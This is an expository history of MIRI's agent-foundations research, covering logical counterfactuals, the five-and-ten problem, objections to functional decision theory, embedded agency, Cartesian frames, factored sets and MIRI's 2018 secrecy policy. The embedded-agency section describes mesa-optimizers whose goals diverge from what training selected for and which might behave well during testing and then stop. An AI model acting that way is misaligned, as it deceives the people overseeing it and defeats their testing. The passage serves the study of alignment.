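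This line of work reached a leading philosophy journal in May 2020, when *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented new counterexamples to both standard theories. The title refers to an older case in which Death predicts which city you will be in tomorrow and waits for you there. You are in Damascus and could flee to Aleppo, but you would lose a night's sleep. A causal reasoner that expects to stay thinks Aleppo is safer, but once it expects to flee, it thinks Damascus is safer, so it never settles on a choice. An agent using functional decision theory knows that Death will foresee either decision, so it stays in Damascus to avoid losing the sleep.

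### The missing theory of counterfactuals

All three theories tell an agent to choose the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the value of an outcome, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent does a. The theories differ only in how they interpret the arrow. An evidential reasoner treats a as evidence and updates on it. A causal reasoner imagines the action being changed from outside while everything it doesn't cause stays the same. An agent using functional decision theory imagines that its decision procedure outputs a, and changes everything that depends on that output.

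A fixed program gives the same output for the same input by logical necessity, so supposing that it gives a different one is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. A claim about what would happen if it did is called a logical counterfactual, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of when such claims are true. Yudkowsky and Soares called the lack of an account the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. They set the question aside and assumed that an agent can somehow imagine the right changes.

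### How a proof can make an agent take less money

The five-and-ten problem shows what goes wrong without such an account. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. In the version in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the agent knows its own program and its world's program, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

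One would expect it to find no such proof. But let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It does not take the $10. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
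4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's own theory can prove this by following steps 1 to 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory then proves S itself. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical error. It can also prove that if it takes the $10, it gets $10, since both conditionals are true when it never takes the $10. As with the cooperating program FairBot, the agent's response to a proof makes the proved statement true. Vladimir Slepnev built an early example of an agent that takes the smaller sum because of such a proof.

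Changing the default doesn't solve the problem. If an agent accepts any proof about what its actions lead to and then takes the better action, it may choose either bill, depending on which proof it finds first.

Using probabilities doesn't avoid the difficulty either. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any result given that it takes the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar failure in an agent that uses market prices as its beliefs. Traders can bet that an action would turn out badly, which makes the agent avoid it. The bets are then never tested, so the traders lose nothing and can make the same bets in the next round.

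One partial remedy is for the agent to occasionally try each action at random. A proof-based agent can instead follow the "chicken rule", under which it takes any action it can prove it will not take. If its theory is sound, no such proof can then exist. These methods can restore the sensible choice between $5 and $10, but random trials can mislead an agent that faces a predictor. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem can't foresee which choices will be random, those choices are uncorrelated with what is in the opaque box. The agent would learn from its trials that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, and would settle on the causal answer of taking both.

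### Objections from philosophers

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published the objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became known, and a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they predict a refusal. Schwarz thought this was insane, since you are already being blackmailed and will never face such a case again, but admitted that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises.

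Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for functional decision theory was that agents using it get more of what they want. Schwarz replied that this depends on how you measure success. Once a blackmailer has threatened to ruin an agent unless it pays $1, an agent that pays does better than one that refuses. Over a lifetime, the agent that refuses may do better because it gets fewer demands. Schwarz added that a designer could get the same advantage by building a causal agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to paying. In another of his examples, you know that having children would make you miserable, but your father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory had advised against having children, you probably wouldn't exist. It therefore tells you to have them, which leaves you worse off than a causal reasoner.

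The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill gave a more extreme case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because it predicted you would take the right one. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box. MacAskill argued that any acceptable theory must recommend the action with the better outcome when the agent is certain what each action will bring.

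Defenders of the theory reply that the story describes almost impossible bad luck. An agent disposed to take the left box dies in one case in 10²⁴ and saves $100 in the rest. Judged before the forecast, that disposition is better unless dying is worse than losing $10²⁶. The two sides agree on this calculation but disagree about whether to evaluate a choice from the agent's present position or from before the forecast.

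Other objections concern the missing account of counterfactuals. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they derive a contradiction and stop. Schwarz pointed out that if an agent supposed a false output of its own program and reasoned the same way, it could derive anything, including that the opaque box is both full and empty. Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated this objection, arguing that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved conjectures even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. Their reply helps an agent that is unsure what its program will output, but not one that has already proved it.

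Schwarz suggested supposing something possible instead: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A." Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision procedure. But the predictor modelled the agent's actual procedure, so to keep the forecast in line with the choice, the agent must still imagine that procedure giving an output it does not give.

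MacAskill also asked when two physical systems count as running the same procedure. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It may be computing something else, or its makers may use the minus sign to mark positive numbers. MacAskill thought nothing in the machine itself settles which. A predictor might also rely on a crude statistic, such as Scots taking one box more often than the English, without modelling anyone's reasoning. Functional decision theory would then seem to recommend taking both boxes. Abram Demski suggested accepting that answer, but MacAskill thought this gave up much of the reason for the theory. MacAskill said that without an account of its counterfactuals, functional decision theory was "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

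### Doubts among the theory's supporters

Some of the people who developed these ideas also lost confidence in them. MIRI (2019) reported that Demski had turned against updateless decision theory around December 2018. Demski moved to approaches that treat learning and choosing as one problem, not separately as the older work had.

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. One problem Dai lists is how to define logical counterfactuals. Another is that an agent can gain by committing to a tough demand before its rivals do, which gives every agent a reason to commit before thinking it through. UDT also assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which people can't do.

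Dai gave another example in which causal reasoners do better. Nearly everyone in a population uses updateless decision theory, nobody can tell who the few causal reasoners are, and random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once. Suppose two cooperators get $1,000,000 each, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other player with nothing. In a population of 99 updateless agents and one causal reasoner, the causal reasoner defects and always gets $1,001,000. The updateless agents cooperate because their partner is probably like them, and they average about $990,000.

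As far as Dai knew, nobody had found a definitive solution to any problem on the list. By then Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory. Other formal work has continued, including the tiling theorems of 2025, but those theorems don't address what would happen if a fixed program gave a different output.

### What a larger workforce achieved

David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers about Newcomb's problem in 2009 and 2020. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered in 2020 favoured one box and 39% favoured two. The rest were undecided or held some other view. Among the 48 decision theorists, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two, the answer that MIRI rejected.

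Opinion hardly changed in those eleven years. In comparable departments, counting those who skipped the question, support for one box fell from 21% to 20% and support for two boxes stayed at 31%. The academic debate continues, and in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), Isaacs and Levinstein argued that evidential decision theory is mistaken but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show why. Levinstein had co-written the 2020 paper on functional decision theory.

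Philosophers have worked on decision theory for more than fifty years, in far greater numbers than MIRI's researchers, and still disagree about which choice is rational. This counts against the idea that more researchers would have been enough, but only for that question. Everyone agrees that the agent in the five-and-ten problem should take the $10, but nobody can explain how a program that knows its own code should work this out. Few philosophers have worked on this computational problem, and most of the progress described here came from fewer than ten people, many of them at MIRI or in contact with it. The philosophers' record is therefore weak evidence of what a larger group could do with it.

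MIRI also had trouble interesting the philosophers who might have helped. Schwarz thought Yudkowsky and Soares's paper made a significant point but was unclear and poorly connected to existing work. He recommended that they revise and resubmit it, but the editors rejected it because it had already been through one round of revisions. Dai thought MIRI might have drawn more interest by presenting the theory as a source of new puzzles rather than a clear advance. These were failures of execution, and Soares's paper with Levinstein, a professional philosopher, suggests that MIRI could have avoided some of them.

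However, better writing would not have supplied the missing idea. Researchers working on logical uncertainty could check each proposal against a list of desirable properties. Those working on logical counterfactuals have test cases, such as the five-and-ten problem, but no agreed criterion for a solution. A newcomer can understand the problem in an afternoon but has no known next step to take, so progress in this part of decision theory seems limited more by a lack of insight than by a lack of labour.

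## Embedded agency: restating the problem

By 2018, MIRI's researchers had a theory of logical uncertainty and some partial results on self-trust, but they still could not explain how a fixed program should reason about actions it won't take. The 2014 agenda had presented these as separate problems. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant traced them all to one assumption in the standard theories of rational action, that the agent stands outside the world it acts on. They published the work in 2018 and expanded it considerably in 2020.

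### A player and an inhabitant

Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him it is a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

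Emmy, an embedded agent, lives inside the world she is trying to change and has no game controller for acting on it from outside. Her next action is a fact about that world, so it is unclear what it means for her to compare it with actions she won't take. She is smaller than the world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She can also alter herself, and she is made of the same material as everything around her.

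AIXI, a mathematical model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, describes agents like Alexei. It works like the program MIRI imagined for a Jupiter-sized computer, except that its hypotheses can be any length. It gives a hypothesis of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). All of its hypotheses are programs that a computer can run, but no computer can run AIXI itself, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant felt they understood Alexei because of this model, and they wanted an equally clear theory of Emmy.

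### Four groups of problems

Emmy's situation differs from Alexei's in four ways. Demski and Garrabrant linked each difference to a group of problems but warned that the groups overlap.

The decision theory problems concern how Emmy should choose. Besides the five-and-ten problem, they include a card game. Alice receives a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoff rewards an honest estimate.

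Suppose Alice has a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and each high card will cost her $1, so she loses 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half, and she always loses 25 cents. So her better policy is to hide even a low card, although showing it would cost her nothing at the time.

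Updateless decision theory gets this right, because the agent follows the plan it would have committed to beforehand. However, this assumes the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation. An agent smaller than its world will keep thinking of possibilities that its earlier self never considered.

The second group concerns models of a world too large to fit in the agent's head. Bayesian reasoning works best when one of the starting hypotheses is true. Suppose a reasoner watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. The reasoner becomes nearly certain of 60% when heads are well ahead and of 40% when tails are well ahead. Over endless tosses, each side repeatedly takes a large lead, so the reasoner never settles on either hypothesis. Emmy's hypotheses also never include the complete truth about her world.

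Her model can also change the thing it describes. For example, if the builders of an unfinished road look at any map published of it and then build a different route, no published map will be accurate.

The third group, robust delegation, is about building a more capable successor that still serves the original agent's goals. It includes the self-trust problem, corrigibility and Goodhart's law, which is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once they optimise for it. For example, height correlates with skill at basketball, but a coach who picks players by height alone will get a less skilled team than the correlation would lead them to expect.

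One partial remedy is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which limits how hard an agent optimises. Suppose people have a source of plans they trust, and their scores for those plans are wrong by one point on average. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring tenth. Even if all the error is in that tenth, the expected overestimate is at most 10 points. If it picks from the best hundredth, that maximum rises to 100 points, so the guarantee weakens as the agent optimises harder. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build successors with the same limit.

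Subsystem alignment, the last group of problems, deals with conflict inside the agent. Someone who can't solve a problem directly may search through many programs for one that works, and the program they find may itself pursue a goal. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a mesa-optimizer. Its goal can differ from what the search selected for, just as evolution selects for reproduction but produced people who want many other things. A mesa-optimizer might behave well during testing and then stop.

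They used a simple case to show how little testing can prove. Someone wants a program that prints only 1s, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can understand the code. Some programs of a given length print 1s for a very long time and then print a 0. To be sure that a program isn't one of these, a tester would have to run it for longer than the slowest of them takes to fail. That time grows faster than any computable function of the program's length, so even a short program can fail too late for any test to catch.

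### A new description of old problems

Demski and Garrabrant called their list "largely a refactoring" of the 2014 agenda. Garrabrant later said in a discussion with John Wentworth that he had started from MIRI's existing research, mostly from Benja Fallenstein's period, and tried to explain why anyone would be interested in those topics. He saw himself as describing a pattern that had already produced the work, not inventing one.

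The four groups support this, though subsystem alignment is a partial exception. It was not among the agenda's main topics, although Eliezer Yudkowsky had described the danger in 2015. It also soon became its own line of research, when Garrabrant and four co-authors developed the idea of mesa-optimizers in a separate paper in 2019.

The reasons for doing the research changed more than the problems did. The agenda had listed things that would be valuable to know when building a safe AI. Demski and Garrabrant instead presented a single puzzle about how agents work, which they approached out of curiosity. As Garrabrant remembers it, the text did not mention AI until an editor worked on it. He and Demski thought the older presentation had misled readers into linking each problem to a particular failure, as if MIRI expected future AI systems to be written in formal logic or to be bad at counterfactuals.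 They were actually worried that developers would build powerful systems while confused about what an agent is.

Wentworth thought *Embedded Agency* came closer to a general theory of agents than MIRI's earlier work, but he objected that Garrabrant had started from MIRI's own open problems. In his view, someone looking for a general theory would start with many kinds of agent, including bacteria, and ask what they have in common. Wentworth suspected that MIRI's problems gave too much weight to self-reference, and if they did, a better description of them would too.

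### Cartesian frames

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) proposed a way to describe agents without assuming that the world is already divided into agent and environment. The name refers to Descartes, who separated the mind from the physical world. A frame is one of many ways to divide the same world. For example, a football team can be the agent, with its opponents and the pitch as the environment, or a single player can be the agent, with the teammates as part of the environment.

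Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns a world a · e to each pair of options (a, e). If the sets are finite, the frame can be written as a table. In the simplest example, the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
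| **Umbrella** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| **No umbrella** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

A property of the world is a set S of worlds, such as the two in which the agent has an umbrella. The definitions are:

- The agent can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S.
- It can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S.
- It controls S if it can do both.

In this frame, the agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because it has one in every world in the top row and in none in the bottom row. It doesn't control the rain, since every row contains one rainy world and one sunny one. It can ensure "I have an umbrella or it is raining" by taking the umbrella, but it can't prevent that statement from being true, because it might rain.

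These definitions use control in place of the usual idea of an agent's output. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the example of a speaker, whose output could be the movements of the mouth or the words. Using control avoids having to choose between them, because the speaker controls both.

The same approach gives a definition of input. An agent can observe S if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following one when S is true and the other when S is false. The agent in the table can't observe the rain, because it lacks the option "umbrella if it rains, otherwise none". If it can see the weather before it chooses, the table has four rows instead of two:

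| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Always umbrella** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| **Never umbrella** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **Umbrella only in rain** | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **Umbrella only in sun** | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

This agent observes the rain, and it also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather.

Garrabrant proved that an agent cannot both control and observe the same property S if the environment has at least one option. Suppose an agent could observe S, and in some column one option led to a world inside S and another to a world outside it. The agent would then have a policy of taking the second option if S is true and the first if S is false. In that column, this policy would make S false if S were true, and true if S were false, which is impossible. So if the agent can observe S, each column lies entirely inside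 S or entirely outside it. But if the agent controls S, every column contains worlds of both kinds.

The definitions have some odd results. An all-powerful agent observes nothing, while a bystander with only one option observes everything, because it can trivially follow any conditional policy. Adding a third column, in which a meteor destroys the Earth before the agent is born, means the agent no longer controls anything. Every row now contains the meteor world, so the agent can't ensure a property that excludes it or prevent one that includes it. Garrabrant's framework deals with this by letting one ask what the agent controls assuming no meteor strikes.

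Frames are most useful for relating agents to each other. Suppose Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the only thing that matters is whether somebody presses it. Alice can ensure a press but can't prevent one, because Bob may press the button, and the same is true of Bob. As a team they can also prevent a press, which neither can do alone. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a paper for philosophers, extends this to companies and their departments, and to a person before and after making a commitment. It also raises, but does not answer, the question of how much a group can achieve when some members don't share its goals, which is close to the question of subsystem alignment.

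### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant replaced this framework within a year. Frames could describe a sequence of moves only indirectly, by reassigning the agent's earlier moves to the environment one at a time. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) judged that frames mostly failed to capture time and built a new theory in which time order follows from a simpler idea.

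The theory starts with a finite set of possibilities, such as the four strings of two bits: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A question about the string divides the set into parts, one for each answer. Three of these questions matter here:

- X: what is the first bit?
- Y: what is the second bit?
- V: are the two bits equal?

A factorisation is a set of questions, each with at least two possible answers, such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility. Any two of X (the first bit), Y (the second bit) and V (whether the bits match) form a factorisation of the two-bit strings, because each pair of answers gives exactly one string. All three together do not, because no string has first bit 0, second bit 0 and unequal bits. The only other factorisation is the single question "which string is it?"

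The questions in a factorisation are its factors, and the theory treats them as independent sources of what happens. The other definitions follow from this:

- The **history** of a question is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle it.
- Two questions are **orthogonal** if their histories have no factor in common.
- One question comes **before** another if its history is part of the other's history, and strictly before if the other's history also contains something more.

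With X and V as factors, each has only itself as its history. The history of Y contains both, because finding the second bit requires knowing the first bit and whether the two match, so X comes strictly before Y. With X and Y as factors instead, each has only itself as its history, and neither comes first.

Garrabrant said he was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences did not list the number of factorisations of a set by its size, because he considered factorisation a natural notion. A set of eight elements has 1,681 factorisations, and a set of 24 has more than 4 × 10²¹. He added the sequence in April 2021.

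### Finding out which bit comes first

The order of the two bits depends on the factorisation, which nobody observes directly. Garrabrant's main example shows that facts about independence can determine that order.

Suppose someone records many pairs of bits and finds these frequencies:

| String | Frequency |
|---|---|
| 11 | 72% |
| 00 | 18% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 01 | 2% |

The first bit is 1 in 80% of the pairs that match and in 80% of those that don't, so X and V are independent. X and Y are dependent because the second bit usually equals the first. Such data could come from sending the first bit over a noisy line that flips one bit in ten and recording what arrives as the second bit.

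The argument relies only on the facts that X is orthogonal to V and that V is not constant, so it applies to every factored set where both hold, including those with factors that the four strings don't reveal.

1. Anyone who knows Y and V can work out X. So every factor in the history of X is in the history of Y or of V.
2. X and V are orthogonal, so their histories share no factor. The whole history of X must therefore lie in the history of Y.
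3. Anyone who knows X and Y can work out V. By the same reasoning, the whole history of V lies in the history of Y.
4. V is not constant, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in the history of Y but not in the history of X.
5. So the history of Y contains the history of X and something more, which means that X comes strictly before Y.

Garrabrant's central theorem connects this argument to data by showing that two questions are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent. A matching theorem covers independence given the answer to a third question. Inferring orthogonality from one set of frequencies still requires assuming that the independence isn't a coincidence.

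This matters even for two fair, independent coin tosses. All four strings are equally likely, so X, the first bit, is independent of Y and of V, but Y and V together determine X. If X were orthogonal to each of them, its history would be empty and it could never vary. No factored set can therefore match all the independences in even this simple case.

### The comparison with Pearl

The model for this work was Judea Pearl's method of inferring causes from statistics. Pearl represents variables as points in a graph, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. He can then often infer which way the arrows point from the pattern of dependence between the variables.

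| Pearl's graphs | Factored sets |
|---|---|
| A graph of variables | A set with a factorisation |
| A path of arrows from one variable to another | One question comes before another |
| No common ancestor | Orthogonality |

Pearl's method needs a starting list of variables. If the list contains only the two bits, the data can't show which came first, because an arrow in either direction fits. The evidence is in V, which an analyst would have to think to add. Garrabrant's method starts from the four strings and covers every possible question about them. The answers to many of these questions determine the answers to others, and the basic version of Pearl's method can't infer an order among variables related in this way.

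The order also gives some guidance on which concepts are basic. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. In terms borrowed from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, it is "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. Colour and number come before this distinction, just as X and V come before Y. Garrabrant thought this captured part of what makes some concepts better than others for thinking about the world.

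### Back to the agent

Garrabrant wanted a theory of time because of a loop that appears whenever an agent plans. A chess player's expectation of what will happen affects their choice of move, and the move affects what happens. If the expectation counts as a copy of the outcome, the outcome seems to cause itself. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he said he had been trying to remove such loops for at least three years.

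In a factored set, the expectation can be a coarser, much less detailed version of the outcome. A coarser version of a question never comes later than a more detailed one, because answering it needs no extra factors. The expectation can therefore come before the decision, and the decision before the full outcome. A real expectation can be wrong, so it isn't just the outcome with less detail, and Garrabrant accepted that this treatment was an idealisation.

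Garrabrant also used factored sets to give a new definition of observation. Under this definition, an agent observes an event if its choice can't affect whether the event happens and, when the event doesn't happen, its choice affects nothing it cares about. When the predictor's coin lands tails and it asks for $100, an agent that sees tails has not observed tails in this sense, because its choice still affects what it gets after heads. This gives a precise reason why an updateless agent doesn't treat the coin as settled.

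Another definition explains why some counterfactuals are ambiguous. In the noisy line example, suppose someone asks what would have happened if the received bit had been different. The sender could have sent another bit, or the line could have treated the same bit differently, and the question doesn't specify which. A question about the sent bit isn't ambiguous, because that bit is a factor by itself.

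### Progress or replacement

MIRI argued in 2020 that research often gets stuck because people use "the wrong lenses" or lack a simple formalism for testing their intuitions. Garrabrant's two frameworks, Cartesian frames and factored sets, partly support this. He gave vague terms such as "observe" and "control" definitions from which he could prove theorems. He also kept most of the first framework when he moved to the second. A factored set with two factors is a Cartesian frame without labels showing which factor is the agent.

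But neither framework explains what it means for Emmy to have options when she is part of the world, and neither helps with the case of a program that can prove it will take the $5. Garrabrant based Cartesian frames on the assumption that an agent can choose freely between options. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, pointed out that it therefore doesn't apply directly to deterministic physical laws. Factored sets also take the agent's options as given, representing them as the possible answers to a question.

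Garrabrant hoped to get closer to that problem by using the probabilities from logical induction to work out which logical facts depend on which. He thought factored sets suited this better than Pearl's graphs but were still far from ready. One obstacle was that a logical inductor would often give four possibilities roughly equal probabilities, as with two fair coins.

Both frameworks also dealt mainly with two of the four groups, decision theory and world-models. Cartesian frames provided a language for describing agents made of smaller agents, but no way to keep the parts working towards the same goal. Neither framework produced a method for building a trustworthy successor. Infra-Bayesianism took a separate approach to world-models.

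Later work has drawn more on the problem than on the frameworks. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most direct repair to AIXI, which is to let the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails. Such a predictor offers few useful guarantees about the actions, so the analysis has to treat them as if an adversary had chosen them. Demski later questioned the use of utility functions and then returned to self-trust. Garrabrant described the team's interests as moving from self-reference to embeddedness and then to abstraction, which is also the subject of Wentworth's work on natural latents.

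The restatements look like real conceptual progress, but they did not advance the central question of decision theory. Garrabrant devised both frameworks, which fits the idea that this research depends on rare insights. He also left well-defined problems for other people, such as whether an algorithm can always decide if a given time order follows from a set of independence facts, and whether the central theorem holds for infinite sets with finitely many factors. Mathematicians could work on these without a new idea about agency, so extra labour would have helped the theory of factored sets. It is less clear that it would have helped with Emmy's problem, because a complete theory of time order could still leave open what it means for her to choose.

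## The unpublished programme of 2017 to 2020

While Garrabrant and Demski were restating the problems of agent foundations, most of MIRI's growth went into a separate programme that began in 2017. MIRI thought good programmers of many kinds could speed this programme up, which had never been true of agent foundations. By 2020 it had roughly doubled its research staff and more than tripled its yearly spending. MIRI's leaders still lost hope in the programme in December 2020, which suggests that a shortage of labour was not what held MIRI back. They had kept nearly all the results private, so outsiders still know little about what went wrong.

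### What MIRI disclosed about the research

The programme grew out of separate ideas from Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Fallenstein had been working on a forerunner since about 2015. MIRI's *2018 Update* named three themes but gave no technical details.

One theme was a new foundation for optimisation. Developers train modern AI systems by gradient descent, in which a program measures how far a network's answers are from the desired ones, slightly changes the network's numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The resulting network can be very capable, but nobody chose its final numbers and it is hard to tell what they do. MIRI feared that a powerful system made this way would pursue aims its developers never intended, as in the subsystem alignment problem. MIRI wanted a method as widely useful as gradient descent that people could understand and direct from the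 start. It was not trying to make a method that was faster or easier to use than existing ones.

MIRI also wanted people to be able to follow an AI system's reasoning, or at least parts of it. Programmers could do this in the older, symbolic style of AI because they wrote the concepts and rules by hand, but MIRI did not want to return to that style.

The remaining theme was experiments on specific alignment problems that were deeper than any yet put into a computer environment. MIRI did not name these problems, but it told prospective recruits that the programme might help with, for example, the question of whether there is a reliable way to limit how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser.

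The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language whose compiler rejects many kinds of inconsistent program before they run. They often thought about the code in terms of type theory, the branch of logic behind such checks. The checks gave them clear feedback, although a program could pass every one and still be based on a useless idea. Researchers working on logical counterfactuals had no comparable feedback.

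The aim was still deconfusion. MIRI told readers that anyone who wasn't excited by logical inductors or functional decision theory probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. It expected most outsiders to see the research as only of academic interest, and said its algorithms would not be classifying images any time soon. The new programme was therefore separate from agent foundations but closely related to it, so what happened to one is relevant to the other.

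Soares also reported that he had found, by chance, a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, in which an agent must decide whether to trust its successor, while working mainly on the new programme. MIRI (2018) described his paper on tiling as forthcoming. But Soares was no longer spending much time writing papers, and no published version is known.

### Engineers, workshops and money

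MIRI (2017) presented the new work as part of a 2015 plan to run several research programmes at once when it could support a larger team. Donations soon made a larger team possible. MIRI raised $5.85 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, and about 42% of it came in cryptocurrency.

Until then, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician. For the new programme it wanted programmers as good as Google's best, and it didn't require a doctorate, a background in machine learning or research experience.

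MIRI found many of its recruits through free four-and-a-half-day workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. It held eight in 2018 and eight in 2019. By November 2018 the workshops had led to one full-time research hire and about ten promising candidates. MIRI was still hiring for agent foundations, but "at a much slower pace".

MIRI aimed to hire about ten new research staff over 2018 and 2019. MIRI (2019) reported that eight had joined and that a ninth would arrive in February 2020, bringing the research team to 20. The new staff included Edward Kmett, who maintained many of the main Haskell libraries, and Jeremy Schlatter, a software engineer who had worked at Google and OpenAI.

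### The case for secrecy

MIRI had published less and less since early 2017. In November 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI kept the research private partly because it thought publication could be dangerous. Soares and his colleagues compared two forms a theory of alignment might take. It might resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single rounded number. The bounds show how large the error could be but don't speed up the calculation, so nobody could use them to build more powerful machines. MIRI would want to publish a theory like that as widely as possible.

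The theory might instead resemble probability theory, which was central to discovering the methods that let programs recognise cats, although knowing it is not enough to write such a program. Publishing a theory of that kind could help people build dangerous AI sooner. MIRI thought that finding out what a particular insight led to could take years, so it preferred to wait before publishing.

Soares and his colleagues also argued that the prospect of publishing made researchers worse at thinking. Some avoided whole areas because they had not yet checked whether ideas there might be dangerous. Researchers reported that they thought more freely and had wider-ranging discussions at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the new policy, they could have an idea first and worry about its safety later. The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own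 impressions, though it is plausible that people think more freely in private.

Publishing also takes time. Soares compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but could convey it only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Most scientists were better off waiting for James Clerk Maxwell's equations. MIRI likewise expected outsiders to gain little from its ideas until someone put them in a simpler form.

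The argument from danger is weakest if advanced AI is close, because a new theory would then have little time to influence how companies build it. MIRI accepted this, but its staff disagreed about how much time was left, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if advanced AI was close. The arguments about free thinking and saving time apply however much time is left.

MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting people, raising money and getting useful criticism would be harder, and other researchers would be unable to build on the work. MIRI still thought its own research would go faster overall.

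Garrabrant, Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and others were exceptions to the policy and continued to publish, which is why so much is known about Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. But most of MIRI's other research was private, and MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of the whole.

### The case against it

At the time, AI researchers routinely posted their papers online for anyone to read. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI's decision as the most extreme response so far to the question of how openly to discuss potentially dangerous work.

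An independent analyst who reviewed AI safety organisations for donors accepted that some research might have to be secret, but argued that donors could not support it on trust alone, because they could not tell whether a group that published nothing had discovered something dangerous or nothing at all. Talented people have sometimes spent years in isolation on pointless work. The analyst also worried that hiding the best research would make the field look unproductive to newcomers. One suggested remedy was for large donors to read the private work and vouch for it.

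Some donors held back. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reports that the fundraiser raised $601,120 against a target of $1 million, down from $947,000 in 2018. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy or could no longer judge whether MIRI's work deserved support. MIRI also listed other possible causes, including lower cryptocurrency prices and changes in tax law, and did not know how much each had mattered. Recruitment seems to have suffered less than MIRI feared, since MIRI came within one or two people of its hiring target.

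One defender of the policy replied that secrecy removed very little scrutiny, because few outsiders had checked MIRI's research even when it was public. MIRI had written a series of formal papers in case a field developed around them, and hardly anyone had read them or built on them. But researchers sometimes respond to a paper long after it appears, and they cannot do so if the result is kept private.

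### The December 2020 statement

A year before the statement, Soares told MIRI's supporters that progress in 2019 had been slower than expected but steady, and that he felt less confused each week. As an example, he described noticing that order theory, the mathematics of how things rank above and below one another, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He had expected exciting results sooner, but had spent much of the time clearing up his own confusions and strengthening his theoretical frameworks. He predicted better results before too long.

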